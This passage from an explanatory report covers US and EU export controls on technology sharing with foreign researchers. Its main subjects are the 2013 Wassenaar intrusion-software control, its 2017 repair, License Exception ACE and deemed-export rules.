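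Rejections are rare, which suggests that the rule seldom stops a particular person from learning a particular thing. The rule could still be a significant burden, because the count of rejections leaves out delays and people who never applied. The count also doesn't measure how many leaks the rule deterred.

The committee wanted to control fewer technologies and guard those more tightly. It also proposed that universities and companies could qualify as "trusted entities", where foreign staff could share less sensitive knowledge without individual licences. Business groups agreed with some of the committee's analysis, but in a February 2008 letter, the NFTC (2008), a trade association, and eleven other organisations questioned whether the recommendations were practical and warned that they could damage American technological leadership. The current rule still depends on a person's most recent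 citizenship or residency.

In *Export Controls* (2011), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, took the low number of licences as a sign of possible danger. It found that from fiscal year 2004 to 2009 the United States approved about 1.05 million skilled-worker visas in high-technology fields for people from 13 countries of concern. Over the same period, BIS licensed the release of technology to about 3,200 people from those countries, or roughly one for every 330 visas. The yearly number of people licensed fell from 655 in 2004 to 375 in 2005, then rose to 568 by 2009.

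GAO acknowledged that many visa holders need no licence, and it did not know how many worked with controlled technology, so the ratio does not measure how often employers broke the rule. GAO did have some direct evidence of violations, because the Commerce Department had fined 14 companies a total of about $2.3 million over the six years for giving foreign nationals unauthorised access. It also reported that officials had checked only 150 overseas visa applications for possible violations in 2009, compared with 54,000 in 2001.

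The same audit describes one of the better-documented cases of wasted effort. The National Institutes of Health, the federal medical research agency, asked the Commerce Department what "use" technology meant and, following its guidance, applied for 37 deemed-export licences. Officials spent 17 months processing the applications, then told the agency that it no longer needed to apply, even though the definition had not changed. A single laboratory had little hope of getting a reliable answer from the department if a large agency could not.

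### Roth and the IEEE

Criminal cases have been rare. The best known is against John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee who worked on an Air Force project to control drones in flight. Roth gave two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, access to restricted technical data and took project documents on a trip to China. A jury convicted him in 2008, and he received a four-year prison sentence, which an appeals court upheld in 2011.

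The Roth case, which many researchers know as a warning about foreign students, shows that a university post gives no immunity when the work is not fundamental research. It is a poor guide to the risk of an honest mistake under the EAR, because prosecutors charged Roth under the stricter arms export law, the contract restricted the data, and the university's export control officer had warned him.

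A better example of excessive caution is the IEEE, a US-based professional association for engineers that publishes many of the main electronics journals. After BIS added the Chinese company Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019, the IEEE told its editors not to let Huawei employees review papers. It apparently feared that sending them an unpublished manuscript would be an illegal export. Chinese scientists protested, and at least one resigned from IEEE editorial boards.

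The IEEE lifted the restriction in early June, less than two weeks after imposing it, once the Commerce Department had clarified the rules. Since 2016, the published exclusion had explicitly covered manuscripts that authors send to reviewers with the intention of publishing them. The damage was brief, and nobody seems to have measured it. But even with lawyers and long experience of publishing, the IEEE didn't trust the exclusion until the government confirmed it. A small group of security researchers would be less likely to get an answer that quickly.

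### The 2024 general licence

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security put new controls on quantum computers, advanced chips and some other technologies. This time it considered the effect on foreign researchers before the controls began. *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) required licences for most exports of the listed quantum items, but made an exception for people already working in the United States or joining a laboratory there.

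Only people from certain countries of concern, including China and Russia, would have needed a deemed-export licence for quantum technology. BIS created a general licence for them, which lets an employer share the technology without applying for each person. The licence excludes people whom other rules already bar from receiving the technology.

In return, the employer or university must report who has received the technology. The first reports were due within 60 days, and later ones are due every year. The rule, which the government publishes online in the eCFR as *Reporting on quantum deemed exports and deemed reexports*, requires each report to contain the personal information that would go into a licence application. GAO lists this as including a résumé, visa type and publications. When the person leaves, the institution has 30 days to notify BIS and must say, if it knows, whether they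 are going to work in one of the countries of concern. BIS can require an individual licence if someone's access begins to look risky.

BIS chose this arrangement because American quantum research depends on foreigners. More than half of quantum-related degrees in the United States go to temporary residents, and companies around the world compete for too few experts. The bureau believed that requiring individual licences for people from the countries of concern would have been "devastating" to progress in the field. The reports let it keep some oversight without making anyone wait for a licence.

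The quantum licence removes delay, but it could still make some employers reluctant to hire researchers from the listed countries, because a laboratory must keep a file on each one and tell the government when that person leaves. BIS could also withdraw the licence, and in the same rule it asked the public what would happen if it did. Work that already qualifies as published or fundamental research needs neither the licence nor the reports.

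BIS was less generous with gate-all-around transistors, a new advanced type. It let companies keep sharing the technology, including future versions, with employees and contractors from the countries of concern who were already on staff when the rule took effect, subject to similar reports. New recruits from those countries were not covered. The bureau reasoned that chip companies already had a strong incentive to protect their secrets by vetting staff and limiting access. Letting existing staff keep their access at least means that a laboratory doesn't have to lock out its own people as soon as a rule takes effect. That problem came up again when the June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models covered the company's foreign employees.

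The Bureau of Industry and Security fully excluded technology for certain chip-etching machines from the new deemed-export requirements and required no reports. It gave technology for 3D printers that make metal parts neither a general licence nor a full exclusion, explaining that it lacked comparable information about that field. Researchers there may still have depended on foreign colleagues just as much.

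## Why did the 2013 control on intrusion software alarm security researchers?

In December 2013 the Wassenaar members added tools for breaking into computers to their common control lists. They wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents and journalists. Kevin Wolf, then the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that no multilateral export control group had tried to cover offensive cyber tools before. *Statement of Kevin J. Wolf* (Wolf 2016) also gives the government's account of what followed. Many security researchers shared the aim but thought the wording also covered their own work.

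### The trade in spyware

After the Arab uprisings of 2011, archives from the fallen governments showed that Western companies had sold them censorship and surveillance technology. Anderson (2015) recounts this history in *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce*, written jointly with Human Rights Watch, EFF and three other groups. According to the comments, France and the United Kingdom proposed the new controls.

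FinFisher was one product the drafters had in mind. Its seller told secret police agencies that it could covertly install spyware by exploiting weaknesses in how computers update their software, according to the legal forum Just Security. In July 2015, while Americans were still debating the controls, leaked documents from the Italian company Hacking Team showed that its customers included Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Sudan.

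### What counts as intrusion software

The Wassenaar definition has two parts, and a program must meet both. First, its maker must have "specially designed" or adapted it either to hide from monitoring tools or to get past a device's "protective countermeasures". Monitoring tools include antivirus programs and firewalls. Protective countermeasures are techniques for running code safely, such as sandboxing, which confines a program so it cannot affect the rest of the machine.

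Second, the program must do at least one of two things: extract or change data on a device, or change the "standard execution path" of another program (the sequence of instructions that program would normally follow) so that it carries out instructions from outside.

The definition excludes debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, copy-protection software and a few other products. It makes no exception for software used with the machine owner's permission. A typical proof of concept on Windows makes the vulnerable program open the calculator, which is harmless but still makes the program run instructions supplied from outside. If the researcher in Ohio had to get past a protection on the German controller, the exploit probably counted as intrusion software.

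### What the members actually controlled

The members did not control intrusion software itself. Wolf explained that anyone with an infected computer might otherwise become an exporter by forwarding an email. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*, based partly on conversations with people who negotiated the text, adds that the drafters wanted researchers and antivirus companies to keep exchanging samples of malware. The new entries covered things connected with intrusion software:

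- Systems, equipment and components for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software (ECCN 4A005 in the American version).
- Software for the same purposes (4D004).
- "Technology" for the development of intrusion software (4E001.c).

Related entries covered the software and know-how needed to make the controlled products.

The first two entries suit a company like Hacking Team because they describe the central system its customers need to prepare spyware, send it to a target's phone and give it orders. The third entry caused more trouble because it brought back part of what the drafters had left out. A researcher could export an exploit freely but might need a licence to explain how to write one. Access Now, a digital rights group, blamed some of the confusion on the definition being separate from the list of controlled items.

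### Five ordinary tasks

Each member puts the Wassenaar text into its own law, so the reach of the control depended partly on how officials read it. The most detailed American readings are in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), the rule proposed by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in May 2015, and in the answers to common questions that BIS published soon afterwards. Bratus (2015), a comment to BIS from the Dartmouth computer scientist Sergey Bratus, quotes many of the answers and disputes them one by one.

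Suppose the researcher in Ohio sends the German company an exploit and a page explaining how to make it work reliably. BIS made clear that the new entries did not cover the exploit, even if the company never published it. But the entries might cover the page, because BIS said that information sent with an exploit could be technology for the "development" of intrusion software unless the sender understood that the information would become public.

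Analysing malware with colleagues abroad raised a similar problem. Researchers could send samples, and BIS said it would not control information on analysing how a program runs. But researchers often study malware in a sandbox built to run it and exchange messages with it, and Bratus argued that such a sandbox is "specially designed" for "communication with" intrusion software. His reading fits the rule's wording, which has no exception for defensive purposes. BIS said it knew of no defensive products that the rule would cover apart from penetration-testing tools, and it invited people to send examples. But it said the rule would cover criminals' exploit toolkits, which defenders often share with each other, if the toolkits were designed to generate intrusion software. The individual exploits in them would not have been controlled.

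The new entries fairly clearly covered penetration-testing tools, such as the commercial version of Metasploit, because BIS named such tools in its proposal. They fell under the words "generation, operation or delivery". Free tools that anyone could download, such as the open-source version of Metasploit, were outside the rules because their makers had published them.

Iván Arce, a co-founder of the testing company Core Security, gave Bratus an example of what this would mean. An American company's foreign subsidiary wants to check 3,000 devices for a newly disclosed flaw, using a commercial tool bought by headquarters. Headquarters could apply for a licence and wait, perhaps for several weeks, while attackers exploit the flaw. Or it could run the test from the United States, but it would probably have to loosen the subsidiary's defences to let the test through, and it might need a licence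 anyway.

The argument that the control covered endpoint security products, such as antivirus programs, was weaker. BIS said that the definition of intrusion software "explicitly excluded" antivirus software, but the proposed text only names it as an example of the monitoring tools that intrusion software evades, and leaves it off the list of exclusions. Critics pointed to the clause on changing a program's execution path. In *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security...*, Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) gave the example of BlackIce, an early personal firewall that installed itself by altering the way Windows ran. They also thought that the definition covered Detours, a Microsoft library for intercepting and modifying programs, which defenders use to patch and monitor software. However, the definition also requires that the software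 be designed to avoid detection or defeat a protection, which is not obviously true of Detours.

It was also disputed whether the control covered automatic updates. BIS said that an updater might have to interact with a computer's protections but did not defeat them, which seems right for a company updating its own product. Bratus gave a better example, the patches that outsiders write for old industrial systems after the original maker stops supporting them. Such a patch may have to bypass the program's checks against tampering and then change how it runs, so it could meet both halves of the definition. The tool that installs it would then be software for the "delivery" of intrusion software. Wassenaar members did not add an explicit note on updates until 2017.

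### What the American proposal added

The European Union adopted the 2013 changes in October 2014. BIS took longer, and the Export Law Blog guessed that it was struggling with the broad definition. The blog later found that BIS had copied the definition without clarifying what it covered. BIS had spent its effort deciding how to license the new items, and it chose strict rules.

Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada. Almost the only licence exceptions left would have been for exports to or on behalf of the US government. BIS would also have withdrawn the exception for mass-market software. EFF pointed out that Wassenaar's rules exempt software that is generally available to the public, so the US version would have controlled some products that the international list did not. EFF gave the example of tools for "jailbreaking" phones, which remove the maker's restrictions.

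BIS promised to look favourably on applications to supply American companies and most of their foreign subsidiaries, the governments of four close allies, and "foreign commercial partners" in certain friendly countries. It would judge other applications case by case, considering factors such as human rights. A commercial partner needed a contract with the American company. But Wolf told Congress that, according to the industry, many of the people who find flaws are self-taught, have no formal relationship with security companies and may be unknown to them until they report something. The favourable policy would not have helped an American company that needed to discuss an exploit with such a researcher.

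The proposal also contained the presumption of denial for products with zero-day capabilities or "rootkits", roughly software that hides an intruder's presence on a machine. Applicants had to explain how their product excluded both, and BIS could ask for the relevant source code. In its answers, BIS said that the proposal did not control a zero-day exploit on its own, but that it would presume a controlled product containing one to be "offensive by design". It expected few, if any, applications for such products.

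Bratus objected that neither "zero-day" nor "rootkit" describes a technical property of software. Whether a flaw is a zero-day depends on who already knows about it, and in academic research only a new technique is worth publishing. Antivirus programs have used rootkit methods to watch what other programs do. A testing company might therefore struggle to tell whether BIS would presume that an export license for its product should be denied.

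BIS admitted in the proposal that it did not know what impact the rule would have. It expected to soften the impact by issuing broad licences for certain customers and countries, but Rapid7 noted that BIS had given no details of these licences.

### Was vulnerability research controlled?

Officials repeatedly said that vulnerability research was not controlled. BIS said researchers would not need a licence to search for flaws, describe them and their causes, or test them by feeding a program unexpected inputs. But it would control non-public technical data for creating an exploit that could "reliably and predictably defeat protective countermeasures" and extract information.

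Bratus replied that this is the information software makers most need. They give low priority to a flaw that existing protections already block, so a useful report has to show that an attack gets past those protections. A maker that receives only the exploit must work out why it succeeds. If the maker gets this wrong, its patch may stop that exploit but leave the underlying flaw open. Bratus was relying on BIS's own account of what it would control, so the bureau could not answer that critics had misread the rule.

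BIS also reminded researchers that the regulations do not apply to published information. EFF replied that many flaws reported to a software maker are never made public, or are only partly disclosed. It also thought the official answers contradicted each other. According to one, a researcher could send a maker a working exploit without a licence, but according to another, the rule controlled "information on how to prepare the exploit for delivery".

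The exemption for published work had little value for Bratus. He had studied the security of "smart grid" electrical equipment under a confidentiality agreement, which he needed to get access to the devices. Many of the graduate students he supervised were foreign, so discussing such work with them could have been a deemed export. He also worried about the private courses that speakers give at security conferences. The materials for these courses usually stay unpublished, and the courses are a major source of the conferences' income.

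Large companies complained more about the number of licences they would need. Martin and Willis (2015), writing for Google, estimated that the company would need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, because the rule could cover emails, entries in bug-tracking systems and some conversations between its engineers in different countries. They asked for a standing exception for anyone who reports a flaw to a manufacturer to get it fixed. Google had an interest in avoiding the paperwork, and its estimate depends on a broad reading of the technology entry.

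Google also ran a bug bounty, which pays researchers for reporting flaws, and by then had paid more than $4 million to researchers around the world. Katie Moussouris of HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, was one of the best-known opponents of the rule. The journalist Karen Epper Hoffman reported the fear that an American who found a flaw in foreign software would need a licence before even telling the maker. The proposal did not go that far, since BIS had said it would control neither the disclosure of a flaw nor the exploit. But bounty hunters often have to argue privately and in detail with a company about how serious a flaw is, and these discussions could well have included controlled technology.

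### Intent and wording

The officials who spoke to Privacy International said they had never meant to catch legitimate research tools. They thought the words "specially designed" would exclude products that could merely be useful to an attacker. British exporters could also ask the authorities to classify a product, taking into account its original purpose. Just Security's writers accepted that the negotiators meant well but did not think the text achieved the negotiators' aim. They doubted that anyone could separate a security auditor's rootkit from the code that installs it.

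Researchers also had some reason to suspect that the control covered exploits, because official accounts of its intent were not entirely consistent. Wolf named Hacking Team, FinFisher's maker Gamma, and the French company Vupen as companies whose products the control was supposed to catch. Vupen was known for selling zero-day exploits, which the negotiators said they had left uncontrolled. Vupen itself thought that the new text applied to its products, according to Just Security's *Changes to Export Control Arrangement Apply to Computer Exploits and More*.

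Critics proposed several ways to narrow the control. Bratus and colleagues wanted to replace "intrusion software" with "exfiltration software", meaning roughly software designed to send out data that it did not create, without informed permission from the data's creator or the computer's user or administrator. This would have made consent part of the definition and focused the control on spying, but it would have missed tools that only break into a machine and leave other software to collect the data.

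Anderson and the human rights groups preferred to keep the Wassenaar definition and change how the United States applied it. They wanted BIS to control technology for developing intrusion software only when it went to governments or was meant for military or police use. That would have exempted the email to the German company while still controlling exports to the spyware companies' main customers.

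The 2013 agreement also contained a more precise entry on systems for monitoring internet traffic. It covers only products that perform every function on a list, including extracting and indexing the content of messages on a national-scale network, searching that content for particular people and mapping their relationships. The American proposal included this entry too, and it drew far fewer comments. This is probably partly because fewer companies make such systems. The drafting probably helped too, because a defensive product is much less likely to do all of those things than to change how another program runs.

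### Why BIS dropped the proposal

Wolf said that while drafting the regulation, BIS began to worry that the technology entry could seriously harm cyber defence, including the government's own. It therefore took what he called the "unprecedented step" of asking for comments on Wassenaar entries before putting them into force.

The bureau had received more than 260 comments when the 60-day comment period ended in July 2015, and Wolf described virtually all of them as negative. *Information Security Controls* (2021), the bureau's later account in the Federal Register, puts the total at almost 300. Commenters mainly objected that the definition was too broad and technically wrong, that licensing would burden legitimate security work, and that the technology entry could cripple research.

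These were predictions, mostly from people and companies that the rule would have affected. Because the rule never took effect, they could not point to a security fix that American licensing had delayed, although there were a few reports of researchers withdrawing work because of controls in other countries. The government's reaction is better evidence that the problem was real. Wolf told Congress that federal agencies responsible for cybersecurity, which had no commercial interest in the rule, had raised the same concerns.

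In December 2015, 125 members of Congress from both parties wrote to the President's national security adviser about the rule, according to the record of a January 2016 hearing (U.S. House of Representatives, *Wassenaar*, 2017). At that hearing, Wolf said the only certainty was that BIS would not adopt the rule as proposed. Ann Ganzer, a State Department official, said that with the information she now had, "clearly we would have negotiated differently" (Nextgov, *Wassenaar Arrangement could get a redo over cyber*, 2016).

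At the end of February 2016 the Obama administration decided to renegotiate the international text rather than have BIS write a second version with more licence exceptions. Exceptions would have left the definition and the technology entry unchanged on the international list, and other governments were already applying both. The administration put removal of the technology control on the Wassenaar agenda, where any change needed the agreement of all 41 members.

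## Which changes repaired the intrusion-software control?

Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker announced an American proposal to delete the technology control in a letter quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2016). The other Wassenaar members did not accept it, but over the next two years they narrowed the wording on systems and software and excluded some defensive work. The United States later added its own licence exception, which is much more complicated than the international text.

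### How security experts joined the talks

From June 2016, two people from the security industry helped the American delegation. One was Katie Moussouris, who had opposed the 2015 proposal and by then ran her own company, Luta Security. The other was Iain Mulholland, chief technology officer of the software company VMware, according to The Parallax's *Uncertain future for Wassenaar ‘cyberweapons’ agreement under Trump*. Moussouris writes in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* that they attended the working-group meetings as technical experts and represented no government department.

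Much of their work was explaining to arms-control officials how defenders operate. One example was WannaCry, a self-spreading program that locked people's files around the world in 2017. During such an outbreak, defenders in different countries send each other the attackers' code, and waiting for licences could delay them by days or weeks. In CyberScoop's *The Wassenaar Arrangement’s latest language is making security researchers very happy*, Moussouris said such incidents would overwhelm "any imaginable licensing system".

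The experts wanted the control to depend partly on why someone was sharing the technology. Arms-control officials call this an "end-use decontrol" and tend to dislike it because they think it is too easy to get around. Moussouris said that detailed technical examples won the other delegates over, but that 90 percent of the work was then negotiating definitions. In a talk reported by Pindrop, a security company, she said the delegates had spent hours arguing over a hyphen. Members did not all mean the same thing by "technology", since only some countries include software in it.

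The first year of talks achieved little. Moussouris said countries got "cold feet" between September and December 2016, when it was also unclear what the next American administration would want. At the December meeting, the members rejected most of the American request but agreed to narrow the control to code used to command and control malware (Abdollah, 2016, *US fails to renegotiate arms control rule for hacking tools*). They accepted the exclusions for defenders a year later.

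### What the members changed

The first change replaced "operation" and "communication with" in the entries for systems and software, which now cover tools for the "generation, command and control, or delivery" of intrusion software. BIS later dated all three changes to December 2017, but the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017) shows that the members had reworded these two entries at the 2016 meeting.

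"Command and control" is the security industry's term for the system through which an attacker gives orders to infected machines. The term describes Hacking Team's product well. It fits a defender's sandbox less well than "communication with" did, because a sandbox that only records what malware sends gives no orders. It is less clear whether the term covers a sandbox that imitates the attacker's server and sends orders to see how the malware reacts.

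Commercial penetration-testing tools remained controlled because Wassenaar members kept the words "generation" and "delivery" in the control. John King, a British export control official, listed such tools as controlled in a July 2017 presentation, the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017). His examples of uncontrolled items were malware samples, bug bounty reports and open-source testing software. King evidently thought bug bounty reports were already outside the control, five months before the text addressed them.

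The second change, in December 2017, was the most important for researchers. The members added a note saying that the controls on technology do not apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". BIS copied both definitions into American law in its interim rule, published in the Federal Register:

- Vulnerability disclosure means "identifying, reporting, or communicating a vulnerability to, or analyzing a vulnerability with," those "individuals or organizations responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", where this is "for the purpose of resolving the vulnerability".
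- Cyber incident response means "exchanging necessary information on a cybersecurity incident" with the same kinds of recipient, in order "to address the cybersecurity incident".

Both definitions depend on who receives the information and why, and neither requires anyone to publish it. This addresses the complaint that the older exemption for published work was useless to researchers who report flaws in confidence. But the exclusion covers only technology, meaning know-how and technical data, and not the tools in the other two entries.

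A second note preserves governments' right to check that exporters are complying. BIS said it did not intend the note to require extra compliance measures, so a researcher relying on the exclusion does not have to file a form.

The third change excluded from the software entry programs designed only to provide updates or upgrades, if they run with the authorisation of the system's owner or administrator and the updated software is neither intrusion software nor a controlled tool for handling it. BIS had already said in 2015 that the control did not cover ordinary updaters, so for most companies the change only added that interpretation to the text. It probably also helps people who write patches for abandoned industrial systems, because their customers agree to the patch. It does not help a company updating its own penetration-testing product, because the product is still a controlled tool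 after the update.

The members did not change the definition of intrusion software. Bill Wright of the antivirus company Symantec told CyberScoop that the new text was "a big step forward" but that the basic problem was still the "vast over-breadth" of that definition. Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, also found it unclear how the changes would help makers of legitimate security tools unrelated to disclosure or incident response.

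### How the United States adopted the new text

The American government spent almost four years reviewing the Wassenaar changes before putting them into its own rules. BIS published an interim final rule on 21 October 2021, so it would take effect while the bureau was still considering comments. The rule adopted the reworded entries and all the exclusions. It also created License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which BIS considered necessary to avoid impeding legitimate research and incident response.

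The interim rule was due to take effect on 19 January 2022. BIS postponed it to 7 March to prepare more guidance, and issued the final version on 26 May. According to the Federal Register (2022), BIS received only 12 comments, compared with almost 300 on the 2015 proposal. This suggests that the new text had dealt with many of the old objections, though it is little evidence of what researchers who never read export regulations thought.

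### License Exception ACE, step by step

Without an exception, an exporter would need a licence to send a controlled intrusion tool to any country except Canada. The current text, the eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, removes that requirement for most exports. An exporter can work through it in five steps:

1. **Item.** Is it a "cybersecurity item"? Published material isn't, nor is an exploit on its own, nor is technology shared for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. These don't need ACE. A tool with working encryption generally stays under the encryption rules, which have their own exception. ACE is for what remains, including testing tools without encryption and unpublished know-how for developing exploits.
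2. **Destination.** ACE is never available for the embargoed countries in Country Groups E:1 and E:2.
3. **Recipient.** Outside Country Group D, both governments and private recipients qualify. Group D contains countries that the United States treats with caution because of national security, weapons proliferation or arms embargoes, and China is one of them. ACE generally excludes their governments. It also excludes private recipients located in the countries listed for national security (D:1) or arms embargoes (D:5), unless they are US subsidiaries, banks, insurers or civil medical institutions. Those four kinds of recipient can receive the intrusion-software items but not the network surveillance systems that the same rule controls.
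4. **Purpose.** Other private recipients in D:1 and D:5 countries qualify if the export is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. A defensive purpose usually doesn't help a Group D government, although there are narrow exceptions for a few places such as Israel and Taiwan.
5. **Knowledge.** ACE is unavailable to anyone who knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to interfere with the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of data or systems without permission from the owner, operator or administrator.

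An exporter who fails one of these steps can still apply for a licence or look for another exception. For example, a tester can usually take tools abroad temporarily on a laptop under the exception for tools of the trade. Running the tools on a foreign client's network from a server in the United States is not an export, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022).

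These answers also resolve the case of the company that wanted its foreign subsidiary to check 3,000 devices. ACE lets American companies send their tools to their subsidiaries in any country not under embargo, so the company would no longer have to wait for a licence while attackers exploited the flaw.

ACE restricts sharing less when foreign colleagues are inside the United States. The limits on private recipients in D:1 and D:5 countries don't apply to deemed exports, so a professor can explain an unpublished exploit technique to a Chinese graduate student without a licence, as long as the student isn't acting for the Chinese government and the professor has no reason to expect misuse. The professor may need a licence to email her the same explanation after she returns to China. This exemption doesn't cover students from the embargoed countries.

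### Three exports under the new rules

The researcher in Ohio reports a flaw to the German vendor by sending it an exploit and a page explaining how to make the exploit work reliably. The FAQs say this needs no authorisation, even if everyone understands that the information will stay private. The exploit was never on the list. The page would be controlled technology in other circumstances, but the exclusion for vulnerability disclosure covers it because the vendor is responsible for fixing the product. The researcher therefore doesn't need ACE.

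A private company in China could receive the same report under the same exclusion. The exclusion removes only this control, so the Entity List and the encryption rules could still require a licence.

**Incident response for a foreign government body.** An American security company finds malware on a ministry's computers and wants to send the ministry its technical analysis and a copy of the program the attackers used to control the infected machines. The analysis can qualify for the exclusion whichever government receives it, because under the interim rule the exclusion applies "regardless of the type of end user". The attackers' program may be a controlled tool. If so, the company needs ACE to send it without a licence. It can use ACE for a German ministry because Germany is not in Group D, but it would need a licence for a Chinese ministry, even in an emergency. Israel's national incident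 response team could receive the program under one of the narrow exceptions, but an Israeli ministry probably could not.

The FAQs make this needlessly hard to work out. According to one answer, exports to Group D governments require a licence "even if the export is for" disclosure or incident response, but that answer doesn't repeat that the exclusion can remove technical information from the control altogether. A company that read only that answer might withhold an analysis it was free to send.

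ACE does not cover a sale of intrusion tools to a security agency of a Group D country, because the sale fails at the third step. The FAQs confirm that a company selling penetration-testing software to such an agency needs a licence, whether or not the product includes encryption.

Suppose instead that a French police force wants spyware to read suspects' phones. France passes the third step, but the seller knows that the police will take data without the phone owners' permission, so the sale fails the fifth step and cannot use ACE. The text makes no exception for police with a warrant. The same force would not need a licence to buy a tool for testing its own network. The fifth step separates spyware from security testing fairly well when the same program could do both, but it depends on what the seller knows and is willing to admit.

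The control is weaker against a company that sells only exploits. BIS confirmed that it does not treat an exploit as a cybersecurity item, even if the exploit can also deliver or control other intrusion software. The company therefore wouldn't need a licence under these entries to sell an exploit to a foreign agency, though other export rules might require one, and military exploits may come under the separate arms regulations.

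### Findings for sale and private research

Researchers who take money for their findings don't automatically lose the exclusion. BIS names bug bounty organisations among the eligible recipients because they help get flaws fixed. A broker who buys a flaw to resell it in secret isn't responsible for fixing it, so an unpublished explanation of how to exploit the flaw remains controlled technology. ACE might cover a sale to a private broker in France, but not if the seller has reason to know that the broker's customers will use the information to break into other people's computers. The seller could still export the bare exploit without a licence under these entries, which is an odd result if the aim is to keep attack capabilities from abusers.

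The exclusion also does not cover some ordinary research. Two researchers in different countries may want to compare exploit techniques in detail even though neither is responsible for fixing a flaw. Commenters on the interim rule said the definitions were too narrow, and one pointed out that researchers share information unrelated to any specific flaw or incident. The commenters asked BIS to broaden the exclusion to cover information that helps prevent incidents, or to extend the exclusion for fundamental research to the sharing of exploits.

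BIS kept the definitions. It replied that much of what worried the commenters was never controlled, such as descriptions of attackers' tactics or warnings that a product has a flaw. That reply covers most day-to-day exchanges between defenders, but not unpublished instructions for making an exploit reliable, which researchers sometimes need to discuss in detail. ACE would generally let an American send these instructions to a colleague at a German company, but not to one at a private laboratory in China with no part in fixing the flaw.

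### Who counts as a government

The test for government recipients covers a government's agencies and "entities or individuals who are acting on behalf of" the government. One commenter warned that exporters would have to check a person's affiliations before communicating with them, which would discourage work with foreign researchers and bug bounty hunters. BIS kept the requirement because Group D governments could otherwise use outsiders to get tools they could not obtain directly. It accepted that exporters would sometimes have to check who they were dealing with, but thought the rule was narrow enough not to unduly affect legitimate work.

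BIS agreed that the definition was vague and added a list of examples to the final rule, including state research institutions, utilities and airports. Utilities, transport services and certain sellers of military goods are covered if a government holds at least 25 percent of their voting securities. These details help a large company that already screens its customers, but they are less useful to a researcher who knows a collaborator only by an online name and cannot look up their employer.

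An example in the FAQs shows how easily a harmless event can require a licence under this test. An American incident-response specialist plans to train a corporate partner's security staff in a D:1 country, and ACE covers the training. Then the partner mentions that a few government officials will attend, perhaps with technical consultants. BIS says the specialist now needs a licence to share controlled items with that audience. The specialist could presumably remove the controlled material or ask the officials to stay away, but would first have to recognise the problem.

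### The burden on small researchers

Grooten (2017) points out in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* that many of those who report flaws or help dismantle criminal networks are individuals or small companies. The exclusion suits them because they only have to ask whether the recipient is responsible for fixing the flaw and whether they are sharing the information for that purpose. To use ACE, they have to know the item's classification, the recipient's country groups and any government connections the recipient has.

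The law firm DLA Piper called ACE "highly fact-specific" in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) and thought this limited it to a narrow subset of exports. BIS was much more optimistic. It estimated that about 1,010 shipments a year under the new entries would qualify for ACE and only 50 would need a licence application. But BIS had no export data for those entries and extrapolated from general figures on technology exports, so its estimate is weak evidence either way.

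BIS also estimated that the whole rule would cost exporters $2,520 a year. It expected 170 applications, including some under older entries, each taking 29.6 minutes at $30 an hour. One commenter called this a gross underestimate, and the bureau replied that nobody had provided data or another figure. But its calculation leaves out the work of deciding whether ACE applies, which could easily cost a small company more than the applications themselves.

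Several of the 12 comments said the rule was hard to understand. BIS reorganised the restrictions after people complained about double negatives, and promised more guidance. It declined to write special guidance for the security industry on when an exporter has "reason to know" of misuse, because it thought its general advice to exporters was enough.

The bureau had trouble with the complexity too. Its final rule corrected a passage that had accidentally let exporters send any cybersecurity item to police in certain countries, when BIS had meant to allow only digital evidence from an attack. The rule also closed a loophole that could have let an exporter avoid ACE's ban on knowing misuse by adding encryption to a tool. As of August 2026, the opening paragraph of ACE still cited the wrong paragraph for that ban, and one answer in the FAQs quotes the 2013 wording that the members had replaced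 five years earlier.

### The European Union's approach

The European Union adopted its current dual-use law, Regulation 2021/821, a few months before the American interim rule. SIPRI (2026), an arms and conflict research institute in Stockholm, says the regulation adopts and expands on the Wassenaar standards and applies directly in every member state. The EU generally copies Wassenaar's wording, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States*, so European researchers get the same exclusions for disclosure, incident response and updates. They also face no deemed-export rule when they talk to a foreign colleague in their own laboratory.

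The regulation adds a control on cyber-surveillance items, which it defines as dual-use items specially designed for covertly watching people by collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunications systems. An exporter needs authorisation for such an item, even an unlisted one, if the national authority tells the exporter that it may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. Exporters whose own checks reveal such a use must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require authorisation.

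SIPRI explains that governments use catch-all controls like this because lists are hard to keep up to date when technology changes quickly. But these controls depend heavily on what exporters find out about their customers, and a spyware company has little reason to look closely.

The European definition separates attackers from defenders better than the definition of intrusion software does. It covers tools designed to watch people, which leaves out unofficial patches, malware sandboxes, and exploits that stop an industrial controller. The European and American rules also differ on police work. The American exception, ACE, requires the consent of the computer's owner, so no police force can receive spyware under it. The EU's catch-all would not cover spyware for ordinary criminal investigations, because it applies only to uses connected with repression or serious abuses.

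But the surveillance test only adds to the control list. A commercial penetration-testing tool that meets the Wassenaar description still needs authorisation, even if nobody could use it to spy on a dissident. The EU also has no exception like ACE written specifically for security work, so European researchers benefit mainly from the exclusions negotiated in 2017.

A similar repair would be harder now. According to SIPRI, a Russian veto blocked several proposed additions to the Wassenaar lists during 2025, and a growing number of states and the EU adopted controls on those items outside the arrangement. If one of these controls burdens defenders, they may have to ask each government separately for an exclusion.

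## How much defensive work was lost, and did the controls stop any abuse?

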